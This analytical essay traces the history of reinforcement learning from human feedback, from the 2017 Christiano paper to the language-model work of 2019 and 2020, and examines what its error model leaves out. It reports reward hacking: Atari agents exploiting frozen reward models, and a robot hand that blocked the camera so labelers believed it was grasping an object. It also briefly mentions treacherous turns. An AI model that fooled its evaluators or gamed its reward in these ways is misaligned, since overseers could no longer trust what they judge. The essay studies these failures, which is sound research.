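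Ibarz and colleagues kept the same correction in 2018 and measured the errors it was meant to cover, finding that their labelers made mistakes in 5 to 10% of comparisons. When they added mistakes at that rate to synthetic feedback, scores in most games changed little, but the agent's score in Montezuma's Revenge dropped sharply. The 2017 assumption implies wrong answers in 5% of even the clearest cases, so it was about right for accidental mistakes.

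### Telling labelers what to want

Christiano and colleagues also influenced the labelers' judgments before applying any formula to them, by giving instructions on what to count as good. For Hopper, the centre of the robot should move to the right, and height breaks a tie. For Ant, a four-legged robot, standing upright comes first and speed second. In Reacher, where a robot arm has to bring a green dot close to a red one, a clip where the dots are close for a while and far apart for a while is worse than one where they stay a middling distance apart. Labelers of Atari games first had to play the game for five minutes.

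All labelers were to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. It didn't matter how the agent got into its situation, or whether it had more lives left. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play.

These rules bring people's answers closer to what the formula assumes. Labelers who follow a written definition of good play have little room to apply their own tastes, and labelers who ignore the agent's situation come close to adding up rewards within the clip. The second rule was necessary because the two clips almost never start from the same situation. Wilson and his co-authors could start both runs in the same place, but most situations in an Atari game are hard to reach on demand. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that different starting points make the comparisons harder to interpret, and offer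 their results as evidence that the algorithm works anyway.

One reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues doubted that labelers judge clips by summed reward alone, and suspected that their preferences follow value or something like it. Suppose nobody scores in either of two Pong clips, but one ends with the ball about to pass the opponent's paddle. The summed rewards are equal, yet most people would prefer that clip. Knox and colleagues later found, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), that a formula based on how far behaviour falls short of the best possible describes people's choices better than summed reward does. Summed reward still remained the dominant model, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), which cites the 2017 paper as its example.

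The authors noticed that labelers sometimes reward promising moves, but described this as a benefit. Rewarding an agent for progress before it reaches the goal, which researchers call reward shaping, can make a task easier to learn. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car. The labelers tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they trained did better than one that used the same algorithm to learn from the real score.

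Ibarz and colleagues found that shaping could also do harm. In Pong and Breakout, their labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeler punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. These labelers had the same instruction to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, so instructions narrowed the gap between labelers and the formula but did not close it.

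The team changed the task where instructions could not help. The standard reward functions for the robots include a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because labelers can't see torque in a clip, and a reward that included it would not represent their preferences between clips well. This was fair in an experiment, since no labeler could have taught the robot to avoid something they couldn't see. But the owner of a real robot, who can't see torque either, may care about energy use and worn joints, which can't be removed from the task.

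The longer version describes the relation between labeler and agent more generally, saying that the work could count as an instance of CIRL, the original assistance game, in which the labeler can only state preferences. The labeler cannot demonstrate, explain or decide what to show next. The paper mentions this restriction but does not discuss its drawbacks.

### The case for scale

Most of the paper's argument concerns how much human time is needed. An agent that learns by trial and error needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues point out that having a person score all of it would take too much time to be practical. A reward model can score every moment after people have judged a small sample.

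The team tested its method on eight simulated robotics tasks with 700 comparisons each and seven Atari games with 5,500 each. On the robotics tasks, agents trained on these comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Human feedback ranged from half as efficient as synthetic feedback to equally efficient, except on Ant, where it did better. The team attributed this to having told labelers to prefer robots that stood upright.

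The Atari results were mixed. With synthetic feedback, agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong, and eventually in Seaquest and Qbert, but never in Space Invaders or Breakout. Human feedback mostly did about as well as synthetic feedback that used 40% fewer comparisons. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, and the paper suggested that short clips of the game are confusing. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's blog post on the work, said more bluntly that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games such as Qbert and Breakout.

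These results are good evidence that comparisons can train large networks, but weaker evidence that human error does little harm, because each result with real labelers comes from a single run. One of the authors was the labeler in two of the robotics tasks, and the authors also gave the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours.

Christiano and colleagues report that labelers had to judge less than 1% of the agent's experience. The Atari figures are consistent with this, since 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or about 0.55%. The paper's abstract on the proceedings website and the DeepMind post both give about 0.1%, which is too low for the Atari games.

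The longer version also compares the costs of computing and human feedback. A day of training on a rented machine cost about \$25, while five thousand comparisons took roughly five hours and cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage. Because these costs were already similar, Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. The published version omits both the figures and this conclusion. Leike and the other DeepMind authors seem to have been less satisfied. On the day the longer version appeared, they wrote that people would have to review fewer clips before the method could apply to real-world problems.

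The cost argument is a reason not to look for ways to learn more from each comparison. But it doesn't address the mistakes that Steinhardt and Evans had described, since a labeler whom the clips consistently mislead costs no more per hour than an accurate one. A richer error model might have been worth using to improve the reward even if it saved no labour, and the paper doesn't discuss that possibility.

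### What happened when the feedback stopped

The 2017 paper also tested and rejected the simpler approach of collecting all the comparisons before training the agent. In this test, the reward model learned only from comparisons from the start of training, when the clips showed an untrained agent acting at random. The test produced the Pong agent that kept returning the ball and never tried to score.

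The longer version by Christiano and colleagues explains why. As the agent improves, it reaches situations unlike those in the early clips. The reward model has captured only part of the true reward, and an agent that maximizes this part can behave bizarrely. Leike and colleagues add that the reward model has to predict rewards in situations where it has received no feedback, and that when it predicts too high a reward, the agent learns to seek out those situations. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent earns a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

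The comparisons in this test were synthetic, so they all agreed with the true score. The endless volleys came from comparing the wrong clips, so a better model of human error would not have prevented them.

Ibarz and colleagues ran a different test, which supported the 2017 paper's conclusion that feedback has to be "intertwined" with the agent's learning. They took reward models from their most successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. None of the nine games went significantly better than when agents learned from a reward model that was still being trained. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and their real scores collapsed while the predicted reward rose. When labelers continued to give feedback, they could mark down such behaviour soon after it appeared, and Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting reward hacking in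 those runs. Their evidence comes only from Atari games, where a person can usually see that the agent is cheating. Within that setting, the need for continuing feedback is the 2017 paper's best-supported warning, because the paper gives both an experiment and an explanation for it, and the later result agrees with both.

### What the paper left out

The paper does not discuss systematic mistakes. The 10% term accounts for accidental mistakes, such as a slip of the finger. The "can't tell" button is for labelers who know they are confused, although the instructions for the Atari games discouraged its use. Neither helps when a labeler is sure of a wrong answer.

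The team had seen this happen with a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. In OpenAI's post, published the day after the longer version, Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray describe how the robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More comparisons from the same camera would have strengthened this error. The researchers solved that particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help labelers judge depth. They also warn in the post that the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. The paper includes neither the robot example nor the warning. A few words would have been enough, as *B-Pref* (2021) later showed. This benchmark for learning from preferences uses the same formula, but notes that the formula has no information about the labeler's systematic biases and that this could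 lead to poor inferences.

The 2017 paper also leaves out labelers who want different things, although the longer version comes close to the subject. Christiano and colleagues give inconsistency between contractors who labeled the same run as one possible reason human feedback did worse than synthetic feedback in the Atari games, and they suggest that a better process for outsourcing the labels might help. That was reasonable where everyone had the same written definition of good play, because two labelers who disagree about whether an agent hit a ball can't both be right. But if they disagree about whether a joke is funny, both may be reporting their preferences accurately. A reward model with one output per situation can only represent a compromise between them, and Christiano and colleagues don't consider that case.

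They also don't mention that people's feedback can depend on how well the learner is currently doing, which MacGlashan and his co-authors had demonstrated with their virtual dogs five months earlier. In the longer version, the 2017 team cites that study but objects that its agent learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which would take far too much human time for tasks that need thousands of hours of experience. The published version doesn't discuss the study.

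One detail of the algorithm might have reduced the problem by accident. In the Atari games, the reward model trained only on the most recent 3,000 comparisons, so by the end of a run it no longer used the judgments people had made when the agent was a beginner. But the authors say they did this to give enough weight to new kinds of situations, and they don't mention labelers whose standards change. By November 2018, Ibarz and colleagues were citing MacGlashan for the finding that human trainers are bad at shaping rewards. Their own labelers had tried to encourage the agent by favouring clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the agent got stuck repeating those fruitless movements.

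None of the three reviewers asked about systematic mistakes, conflicting wishes or changing standards. In the table, "argued for" means at least one version of the paper gives a reason for the choice, "stated" means the authors mention the choice without defending it, and "silent" means they don't mention the objection.

| Simplification | What the authors wrote about it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in place of demonstrations | Some behaviour is too hard for people to demonstrate | Argued for |
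| Comparisons in place of scores | People compare more consistently than they score | Argued for |
| Clips of one to two seconds | Whole runs take about ten times as much human time per comparison, and single frames give too little context | Argued for |
| Clips that start from different situations | This complicates interpretation, but the algorithm copes | Argued for |
| A 10% chance of a random answer | Human error doesn't vanish when the choice is easy; no reason for the figure of 10% | Argued for |
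| No penalty for torque | Labelers can't see torque | Argued for |
| No discounting within a clip | Discounting would also have been reasonable | Stated |
| Reward from the current observation and action | Other tasks might need the whole history | Stated |
| Level of the rewards left open | Comparisons don't determine it, so the average is set to zero | Stated |
| Questions chosen by disagreement | A crude approximation that sometimes does harm | Stated |
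| Labelers can only state preferences | A restricted form of CIRL (longer version only) | Stated |
| No systematic mistakes | Nothing in the paper; a warning in OpenAI's blog post | Silent |
| Labelers all want the same thing | Only a remark on inconsistent contractors (longer version only) | Silent |
| Feedback doesn't depend on the agent's current behaviour | Nothing; the longer version cites the relevant study for its cost | Silent |

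## Did its authors know the objections they left out?

Paul Christiano, the RLHF paper's first author, knew at least one of the omitted objections. The paper does not discuss systematic mistakes, but two years earlier he had published an essay on why simple models of human error are inadequate.

### Two essays from 2015

Christiano called the essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The copy on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, is a repost, but *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) gives the original's date as 2015.

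The essay examines a plan for controlling AI in which a system observes what its user says and does, infers what the user wants, and helps bring it about. Christiano liked this plan but thought it rested on an optimistic assumption. To isolate that assumption, he imagined an algorithm with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considered even this problem wide open.

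The difficulty appears when a machine has to do better than the person it learns from. A perfect model of a town planner can produce the plans the planner would draw up. To produce better ones, the machine has to know which of the planner's habits are mistakes and which reflect what the planner wants. Predicting the planner more accurately doesn't help, because an accurate prediction includes the mistakes. Only the error model, which describes how the planner goes wrong, can separate the two, so Christiano called it "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

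Christiano then criticised the error models in use. Some added noise to the observations, and others assumed that people choose partly at random but favour the better actions. He objected that human beings "are not rational agents with some noise on top". But the RLHF paper uses this kind of model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, labelers choose at random with a bias towards the better clip, and the 10% correction adds more randomness.

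Christiano had also described where a simple error model is good enough, which helps explain the apparent contradiction. In a narrow enough domain, people act roughly rationally and the model is approximately right. He thought it could work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting policy. Judging whether a simulated robot has moved to the right is a narrow task. The passage is therefore the closest thing to an advance justification for the 2017 error model, but that justification would no longer apply once the tasks became broader.

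Christiano defended modest aims at more length in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an October 2015 essay on the website Arbital. An ambitious system would learn what people want in the very long run, well enough that if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the civilization they would have wanted. A narrow system would learn that someone wants to book an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It might correct some of that person's errors, but only those the person could recognise.

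Christiano himself raised the obvious objection that a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and that people will eventually want to use those plans. He replied that people have clear shorter-term goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems, and that a machine could use all its ingenuity to pursue these without settling what people ultimately value. It could also help people deliberate with fewer errors, or work with them on plans they could not have made alone. He expected good narrow learning to make even superintelligent systems much easier to control, though he conceded that nobody yet understood the relationship very well.

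These replies reduce how much information about human error a machine needs, but it still needs some. People can believe they control a system when they don't, and a machine that learned from their judgments could learn to preserve that belief instead of their control. Christiano acknowledged part of this difficulty when he wrote that the machine would need a robust concept of "meaningful control".

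At the end of the essay, he thanks Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans for helpful discussion. Two months later, they and Noah Goodman published their paper on inferring the preferences of people with biases. The essay's acknowledgment is better evidence than the RLHF paper's thanks to Evans for reading a draft, because it shows that he and Evans had discussed learning people's values, though not necessarily biases.

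### Scarce judgments and wrong ones

The following year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five research problems that its authors thought were ready for experiments. Christiano was a co-author, as was Jacob Steinhardt, who later wrote the 2017 essay on misspecification with Evans.

They illustrated the problems with a robot that cleans an office. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might engage in reward hacking by switching off its cameras or covering the mess with something it can't see through. The problem they called scalable oversight arises when the robot's work takes too much effort to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones that someone may have lost. It can ask people whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every object it picks up.

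"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes scalable oversight as a problem in which the designer knows the correct objective or has a way to evaluate it, such as consulting a person. The machine makes mistakes because it has to extrapolate from too few answers, and the paper assumes those answers are right.

The RLHF paper has the same priorities. The team worked hard to reduce the number of judgments they needed, and they treated each judgment as correct apart from random slips. If they thought of human feedback mainly as scarce, they could have overlooked systematic mistakes without deciding to ignore them. That is an inference, but it would explain how the paper could leave out an objection that a member of the team had raised in his own 2015 essay.

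*Concrete Problems* also helps to explain why the team used only a restricted form of CIRL, the original assistance game. Amodei and colleagues discuss CIRL as a way to stop a machine from doing incidental damage, but they judge that practical systems with a rich enough model for this are still a long way off. Christiano and Amodei had therefore considered the richer approach a year before the RLHF paper and had a practical reason to be sceptical of it, which they did not repeat in 2017.

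A research agenda by Taylor and co-authors (2016) shows that more of the team knew the people studying biased preferences. It cites two 2015 papers by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman on people who reason imperfectly. Its acknowledgments thank Christiano, and to a lesser extent Amodei, for many of the initial ideas, and Jan Leike, Evans and Steinhardt for valuable conversations. So three of the RLHF paper's six authors had contributed to an agenda that cites this research. They may not have read everything it cites, though, and the acknowledgments provide no evidence about the other three, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg.

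### What they said when the paper came out

Christiano and colleagues present their method as a response to the worry that AI systems' objectives may not match human values. They write that communicating "our actual objectives" to an agent would be a significant step towards addressing this worry. The phrase leaves out the difficulty Christiano describes in his essay, that a person who judges badly may communicate something other than their actual objective.

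In DeepMind's blog post, Leike and colleagues wrote that a person who gives feedback throughout training can spot and correct any undesired behaviour, and called this a crucial part of any safety system. OpenAI's post, published the next day, contained a counterexample, the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. A labeler who believed the robot was holding the object would not have known to correct it.

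OpenAI described such cases as policies that "trick the evaluators". In the research on inferring preferences, people make their mistakes regardless of the algorithm, as when someone walks to a closed café. But in RLHF, the algorithm searches for behaviour that people rate highly, so it can find behaviour they rate highly by mistake and make such mistakes much more common.

Suppose a robot hand can move in a thousand ways. Labelers judge 999 of them correctly but mistake the remaining one for a perfect grasp, so if they saw each movement equally often, their error rate would be one in a thousand. But reinforcement learning trains the robot toward the movement with the highest score. If the fake grasp scores as well as a real one and is easier to learn, the robot will probably learn to make it every time. So an error rate that would be negligible in a survey can ruin an agent's training.

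Amodei and Christiano wrote OpenAI's post with a third author, so they must have known that labelers make systematic mistakes. Adding lines to the picture was a sensible fix in that case, but it worked only because someone had noticed the problem and knew what the robot was supposed to do.

In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), Amodei also acknowledged that the results were limited to very simple environments. He suggested letting people give feedback in words or point to the parts of the screen that showed good behaviour, so they could tell the algorithm more in less time. Such feedback might also reveal some mistakes, because a labeler who explained that the hand had picked up the object would give researchers a claim to check. But Amodei was talking about how much people could communicate, which again treats human feedback as scarce.

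### Christiano's later explanation

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his 2023 account of his motives, Christiano writes that his basic view of alignment goes back to 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to take actions that scored well. But he expected simple versions to run into trouble and thought they might be completely unworkable.

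One reason was that consequences are hard to evaluate. Another was that a system might take a "treacherous turn", behaving well until it can do serious harm and then acting too quickly for anyone to stop it. Christiano was interested in two kinds of remedy. In iterated amplification, a person works with AI assistants on problems too hard to handle alone, and the next system learns from the results. In adversarial training, researchers look for situations in which a system behaves badly and train it on them.

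According to Christiano, few people wanted to discuss these remedies before 2017. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many who worked on alignment, thought that learning from expensive human evaluations was impractical for "more boring reasons", so they saw no point in worrying about how it would fail if it did work. He therefore set out to make the basic method work, partly to motivate research on the remedies.

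The choice of human labelers fits this account. Christiano had considered having a program supply the feedback, which would have shown that an agent could learn from a practical number of judgments. Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that using people from the start would be more compelling. A careful model of the labelers' biases would have done little to persuade sceptics, who doubted that the method was practical.

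Christiano also gives a more general reason for starting with a crude method. He argues that much of the older alignment research addresses problems that RLHF would already solve, and is necessary only if RLHF needs too much human feedback. He therefore thinks researchers should learn how the simple method fails before building a more elaborate one. This is a reason to postpone a richer error model, although he does not mention error models in this passage.

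Christiano wrote this more than five years after the paper, but older documents support his account of the problem of cost. The 2016 paper describes expensive evaluation as an open problem, and Christiano and colleagues claim in their abstract to have made human oversight cheap enough for practical use with state-of-the-art systems. Other early evidence suggests that he also worried about people's ability to evaluate. Taylor cites his April 2016 essay on the "informed oversight problem", which is how to help an overseer judge a system's work accurately, and says that he strongly influenced the agenda's treatment of it.

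Older documents provide less support for his claim that RLHF was meant to prompt work on the remedies. The 2017 paper lists four aims in its introduction: to handle tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, to let non-experts teach agents, to scale to large problems, and to use little feedback. It does not mention preparing for amplification as an aim. Christiano may well have had that aim, but readers could not have learned from the introduction that the method was meant as a first step towards something else.

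### What the DeepMind authors wrote a year later

Leike, Martic and Legg, the 2017 paper's three DeepMind authors, were more explicit in a paper they co-wrote the following year. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes extending the method from games to tasks as complex as software engineering or running a business. Leike and his colleagues discuss the problems they expect and concrete ways to reduce them, but say that nobody yet knows how severe the problems are or whether researchers can overcome them. They warn readers not to mistake the proposal for a plan guaranteed to produce aligned agents.

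The proposal rests on two stated assumptions: that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For tasks too complex for a person to evaluate directly, the proposal includes recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help the user evaluate the next agent.

The 2017 paper left out the question of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine the preferences of different people. Half of its authors later called the question's importance obvious, but again excluded it and restricted themselves to aligning one agent with one user.

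All this is strong evidence that by 2018 these authors regarded reward modelling as a bet. It is weaker evidence of what they thought in June 2017, because by 2018 they had seen another year of experiments, including the ones in which Atari agents exploited frozen reward models.

### Does asking for judgments avoid the problem?

Christiano's essay and most of the research before 2017 were about machines that infer what people want from how people behave. In RLHF, people judge what a machine does. If this change removes the objection, the authors had no need to answer it.

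There is a good case that RLHF avoids the objection Christiano raised in 2015, that a machine can improve on a person's behaviour only if it has a model of that person's mistakes. With RLHF, a machine can improve without one, because people can often recognise behaviour that they could not produce. The labelers only had to pick the better attempt at a backflip for the algorithm to learn how to do one, and it needed no model of why they couldn't do backflips themselves.

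Leike and colleagues put this in terms of credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a good or bad result. People who demonstrate a task have to solve this problem first, and will demonstrate badly if they solve it badly, while people who evaluate results can leave it to the reinforcement learning algorithm. Leike and colleagues argue that feedback requiring people to know nearly optimal behaviour typically doesn't lead to strongly superhuman performance, whereas evaluation can.

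Judgments may also avoid some of the biases that researchers had studied, because people can recognise what is good even when they fail to do it. A smoker who regrets each cigarette still smokes, so an algorithm that learns from their behaviour will infer that they want to. If the same person compares recordings of a day with cigarettes and a day without, they may well prefer the day without. Someone who puts off writing a paper until the last day can likewise recognise that starting earlier would have been better.

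The counterargument is that a judgment is also behaviour. The table in Christiano's easy problem contains everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, including which key they would press after watching any two clips. The plan he was criticising involved observing what users say as well as what they do. So the easy problem already gives the algorithm every comparison that RLHF could collect, and he still thought it was unsolved.

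The robot hand shows why more comparisons would not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of their paper on irrational agents, write $p(R)$ for the behaviour that results when a planner $p$ acts on a reward $R$. One explanation of the labelers' choices is that they want the hand to look as if it is holding the object, and see correctly that it does. Another is that they want it to hold the object, and misjudge the depth. Both explanations predict the same key presses:

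$$p_{\text{accurate}}(R_{\text{look}}) = p_{\text{misled}}(R_{\text{hold}})$$

Comparisons from the same camera, however many are collected, cannot show whether labelers preferred the behavior or were misled about it. The Bradley–Terry model favours the first explanation because it has no term for a misled labeler. OpenAI's researchers knew that the labelers had been misled only because they had set the task themselves.

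Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra knowledge that any such inference needs "normative assumptions". They point out that Evans and his co-authors could infer preferences successfully because they considered only six kinds of planner. Armstrong and Mindermann don't mean this as a criticism, since some restriction is unavoidable. RLHF assumes only one kind of planner, and it works well as long as that assumption is close to the truth.

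Their paper also suggests that we can recognise manipulation by whether a machine pushes people into situations where their choices serve their own wishes very badly. The robot hand fits this description, though nobody intended it, because training moved the robot's behaviour towards the one position in which the labelers' choices no longer served their purpose.

Asking for judgments therefore avoids only part of the objection. It helps when people know what is good but fail to do it, though not when they are wrong about what they see or what will follow from it. Someone who doesn't know that a café has closed will walk there, and will also prefer a clip of a robot walking there. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had written about "ignorant, inconsistent agents", and comparisons mainly address the inconsistency.

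The second assumption in the 2018 proposal, that evaluation is easier, can be true of a task even when evaluation is unreliable. Leike and colleagues say that "easier" could refer to the labour, the effort or the number of insights that a task requires, none of which measures accuracy. Judging the fake grasp took little effort, but the labelers got it wrong.

The first assumption, that a system can learn intentions accurately enough, has to cover such cases. Leike and colleagues defend it by pointing out that most people learn what others want, and that neural networks can learn vague concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labeled examples. But anyone can look at a photograph of a cat labeled as a dog and correct the label, while there is often no independent way to check a label that expresses what a person wants. People who guess each other's intentions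 also share much background knowledge about what people tend to want and where they tend to go wrong, and a reward model trained only on comparisons doesn't start with that knowledge.

They also give a short proof that a suitable reward function exists whenever aligned behaviour is possible, since one could reward the agent every few steps if everything it has done so far is aligned. This shows that a single reward function is enough in principle, but not that people's feedback will lead to that function. Their conclusion explicitly depends on having the right data.

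### Hard tasks and easy mistakes

In 2023, Christiano emphasised that people can't evaluate the consequences of some actions. The 2017 paper leaves out a different problem, which is that people can be consistently wrong. The two overlap because people judging tasks beyond their ability will often make mistakes, but those mistakes distort the reward mainly when labelers keep making the same ones without realising it.

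The remedies also overlap only partly. An AI assistant with a view from a second camera could have told the labelers that the hand wasn't touching the object, but one that had learned from the labelers' judgments might have accepted the fake grasp too. Amplification and recursive reward modelling can therefore help people who lack information or time, but they can also pass a mistake from one system to the next unless something independent of the original judgments reveals it.

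The two problems may also arise at different times. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says that almost all the arguments against this approach to alignment apply only once systems have passed human ability, and that it isn't clear how far past. Someone who believes this can reasonably build the simple method first and improve the evaluation later. But a badly placed camera made the simple error model fail on the robot hand, which was nowhere near human ability and had a task narrow enough for Christiano's own 2015 test.

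It is fair to say that Christiano knew the objection about systematic error, and that Amodei had at least seen the failure it describes. Christiano had also published general reasons for accepting a simple error model in narrow domains, but the 2017 paper does not apply them to labelers' comparisons. Leike probably knew of the objection too, since he had written with Evans and talked to people who worked on the problem. The only evidence for Brown, Martic and Legg is the paper that all six signed, and a co-author may not share the first author's reasons for what a paper leaves out. Evans's comments on the draft, if anyone still has them, would be the best evidence of whether the team discussed the omission.

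## What was dropped or added when the method moved to language models?

Three of the 2017 paper's six authors, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, later helped to apply its method to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to continue book extracts in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on summaries and used larger models. Christiano led that team, and Amodei was again a co-author.

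A reader of the two papers would have had trouble tracing the method back to inverse reinforcement learning, because neither cites Ng and Russell or the essay by Steinhardt and Evans. Stiennon and colleagues write that their approach to reward modelling came from "learning to rank", the research behind the ordering of search results, and they mention the 2017 paper only as part of related work on simulated environments. This describes the mathematics reasonably well, since ranking researchers also fit scores to comparisons. But a reader who followed that account would find research on search engines and miss the criticisms of the error model.

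### One reward for a whole answer

In 2017, labelers compared clips of a second or two, and the reward model scored each moment. With text, labelers judge a whole continuation or summary. The reward model takes the prompt and answer together and produces one score, which the language model receives only when the text is complete.

Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four answers to the same prompt and asked for the best one. Reading the prompt takes time, they explain, and a labeler who chooses among four gets more out of each reading. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the model's probability that the labeler picks answer $b$ is

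$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Four answers with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0 have probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. With only two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Stiennon and colleagues went back to pairs without saying why, and wrote the penalty for each judgment as

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

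The move from clips to whole answers removed several of the 2017 simplifications, although neither team presents it that way. Two answers to one prompt start from the same situation, which the clips almost never did. The reward can depend on everything the model has written, not just the latest observation. Both teams turned discounting off, so the reinforcement learning algorithm and the comparison formula now both weight early and late rewards equally. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless even when answers differ in length, because each answer gets one reward. The reviewer's doubt, that people also judge how promising a position is, matters less when the labeler can see the finished text. It would matter again in a long conversation, where a reply may be good because it sets up the next question.

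### The pretrained start and the KL penalty

The Atari agents had started by pressing buttons at random, but GPT-2 could already write. Ziegler and colleagues used it as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model, because a reward model for text has to process language too. They tried to make the two share a network, partly to keep the reward model strong enough to prevent the policy from exploiting it. They reported that this failed because the training data was too unbalanced, with at most 60,000 human judgments for the reward model and two million practice answers for the policy.

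A model that can already write can also forget how to. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward, following Natasha Jaques and her co-authors, who had used one for generating music and dialogue. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\rho$ the model it started from, the full reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

The average of that logarithm over the trained model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence "KL penalty". Suppose training has made a summary 1,000 times more likely. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so with a $\beta$ of 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.35. To offset it, the summary needs a reward high enough for the reward model to predict that labelers would prefer it 59% of the time to a summary with no penalty.

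Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the answers varied. It also stops the policy from moving too far from text on which the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it supplies part of the goal: labelers judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues repeat the first two reasons, the second of which addresses the failure that Christiano and colleagues had seen in Pong.

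The 2019 team also tested the penalty in an experiment that used a program trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews in place of the labelers. Models that moved further from GPT-2 earned higher rewards but wrote less natural text, and models trained without the penalty produced strings of repeated words.

The mathematics also shows what the penalty can't do. The policy with the highest penalised reward is

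$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty multiplies the original model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Gibberish starts with such a low probability that only an enormous reward could make it common. But when the penalty's weight, $\beta$, is 0.05, a reward advantage of just 0.2 multiplies an answer's odds against a rival answer by about 55. If the original model already gives that answer fairly often, it can displace most of the others. The penalty therefore does little about ordinary text that labelers overrate, although it protects against strange text that the reward model overrates.

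### The ensemble, the queries and the error term

The 2019 and 2020 papers leave out the three parts of the 2017 algorithm that dealt with uncertainty or error: the ensemble of reward models, the rule for choosing which clips to show raters, and the assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

| | Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Ibarz and colleagues (2018) | Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | Stiennon and colleagues (2020) |
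|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Average of three networks, usually | One network | One network | One network, the best of 3 to 10 |
| What labelers see | Pairs on which the networks disagree | Random pairs | Fresh samples from the model | Samples from many models, with no systematic plan |
| Allowance for random answers | 10% | 10% | None | None |
| When labelers give feedback | During training | During training | During training or beforehand | In large batches between rounds of training |

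Ibarz and colleagues had found no benefit from the ensemble and the queries. Amodei and Geoffrey Irving worked on both that paper and the 2019 one, so the later team knew of the result. But Ziegler and colleagues don't cite it as a reason for dropping these parts, or mention that the method ever had them. They mention active learning, which means choosing the most informative questions, only as something to try in future.

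The Atari result seems to hold for text too. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested using an ensemble to choose which summaries people should compare, based either on disagreement within the ensemble or on a related rule. Neither brought a significant improvement on real human judgments, probably because the ensemble estimated its own uncertainty poorly. So the 2019 team lost little by not choosing comparisons this way.

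Stiennon and colleagues could even have built an ensemble, because they trained between three and ten reward models with different random starting values and data orders. They found that these differences affected the results, and kept the model that did best on held-out judgments. They don't say whether averaging the models would have been better.

The error term is a different case, because nobody gave a reason for dropping it. Ibarz and colleagues still used it in November 2018. By September 2019 it was gone, although keeping it would have taken one line of code. With four options, a 10% chance of a random answer changes the formula to

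$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.025$$

Neither language paper mentions the constant-error term or reports testing the effect of leaving it out. The 2017 justification was that people make mistakes at a constant rate however easy the choice is, which applies as much to tired people reading summaries as to people watching robots. Both teams must have known about it, since they included Christiano and Amodei, who had published it. Ziegler and colleagues also cite a 2017 study of machine translation that tried several models of human error.

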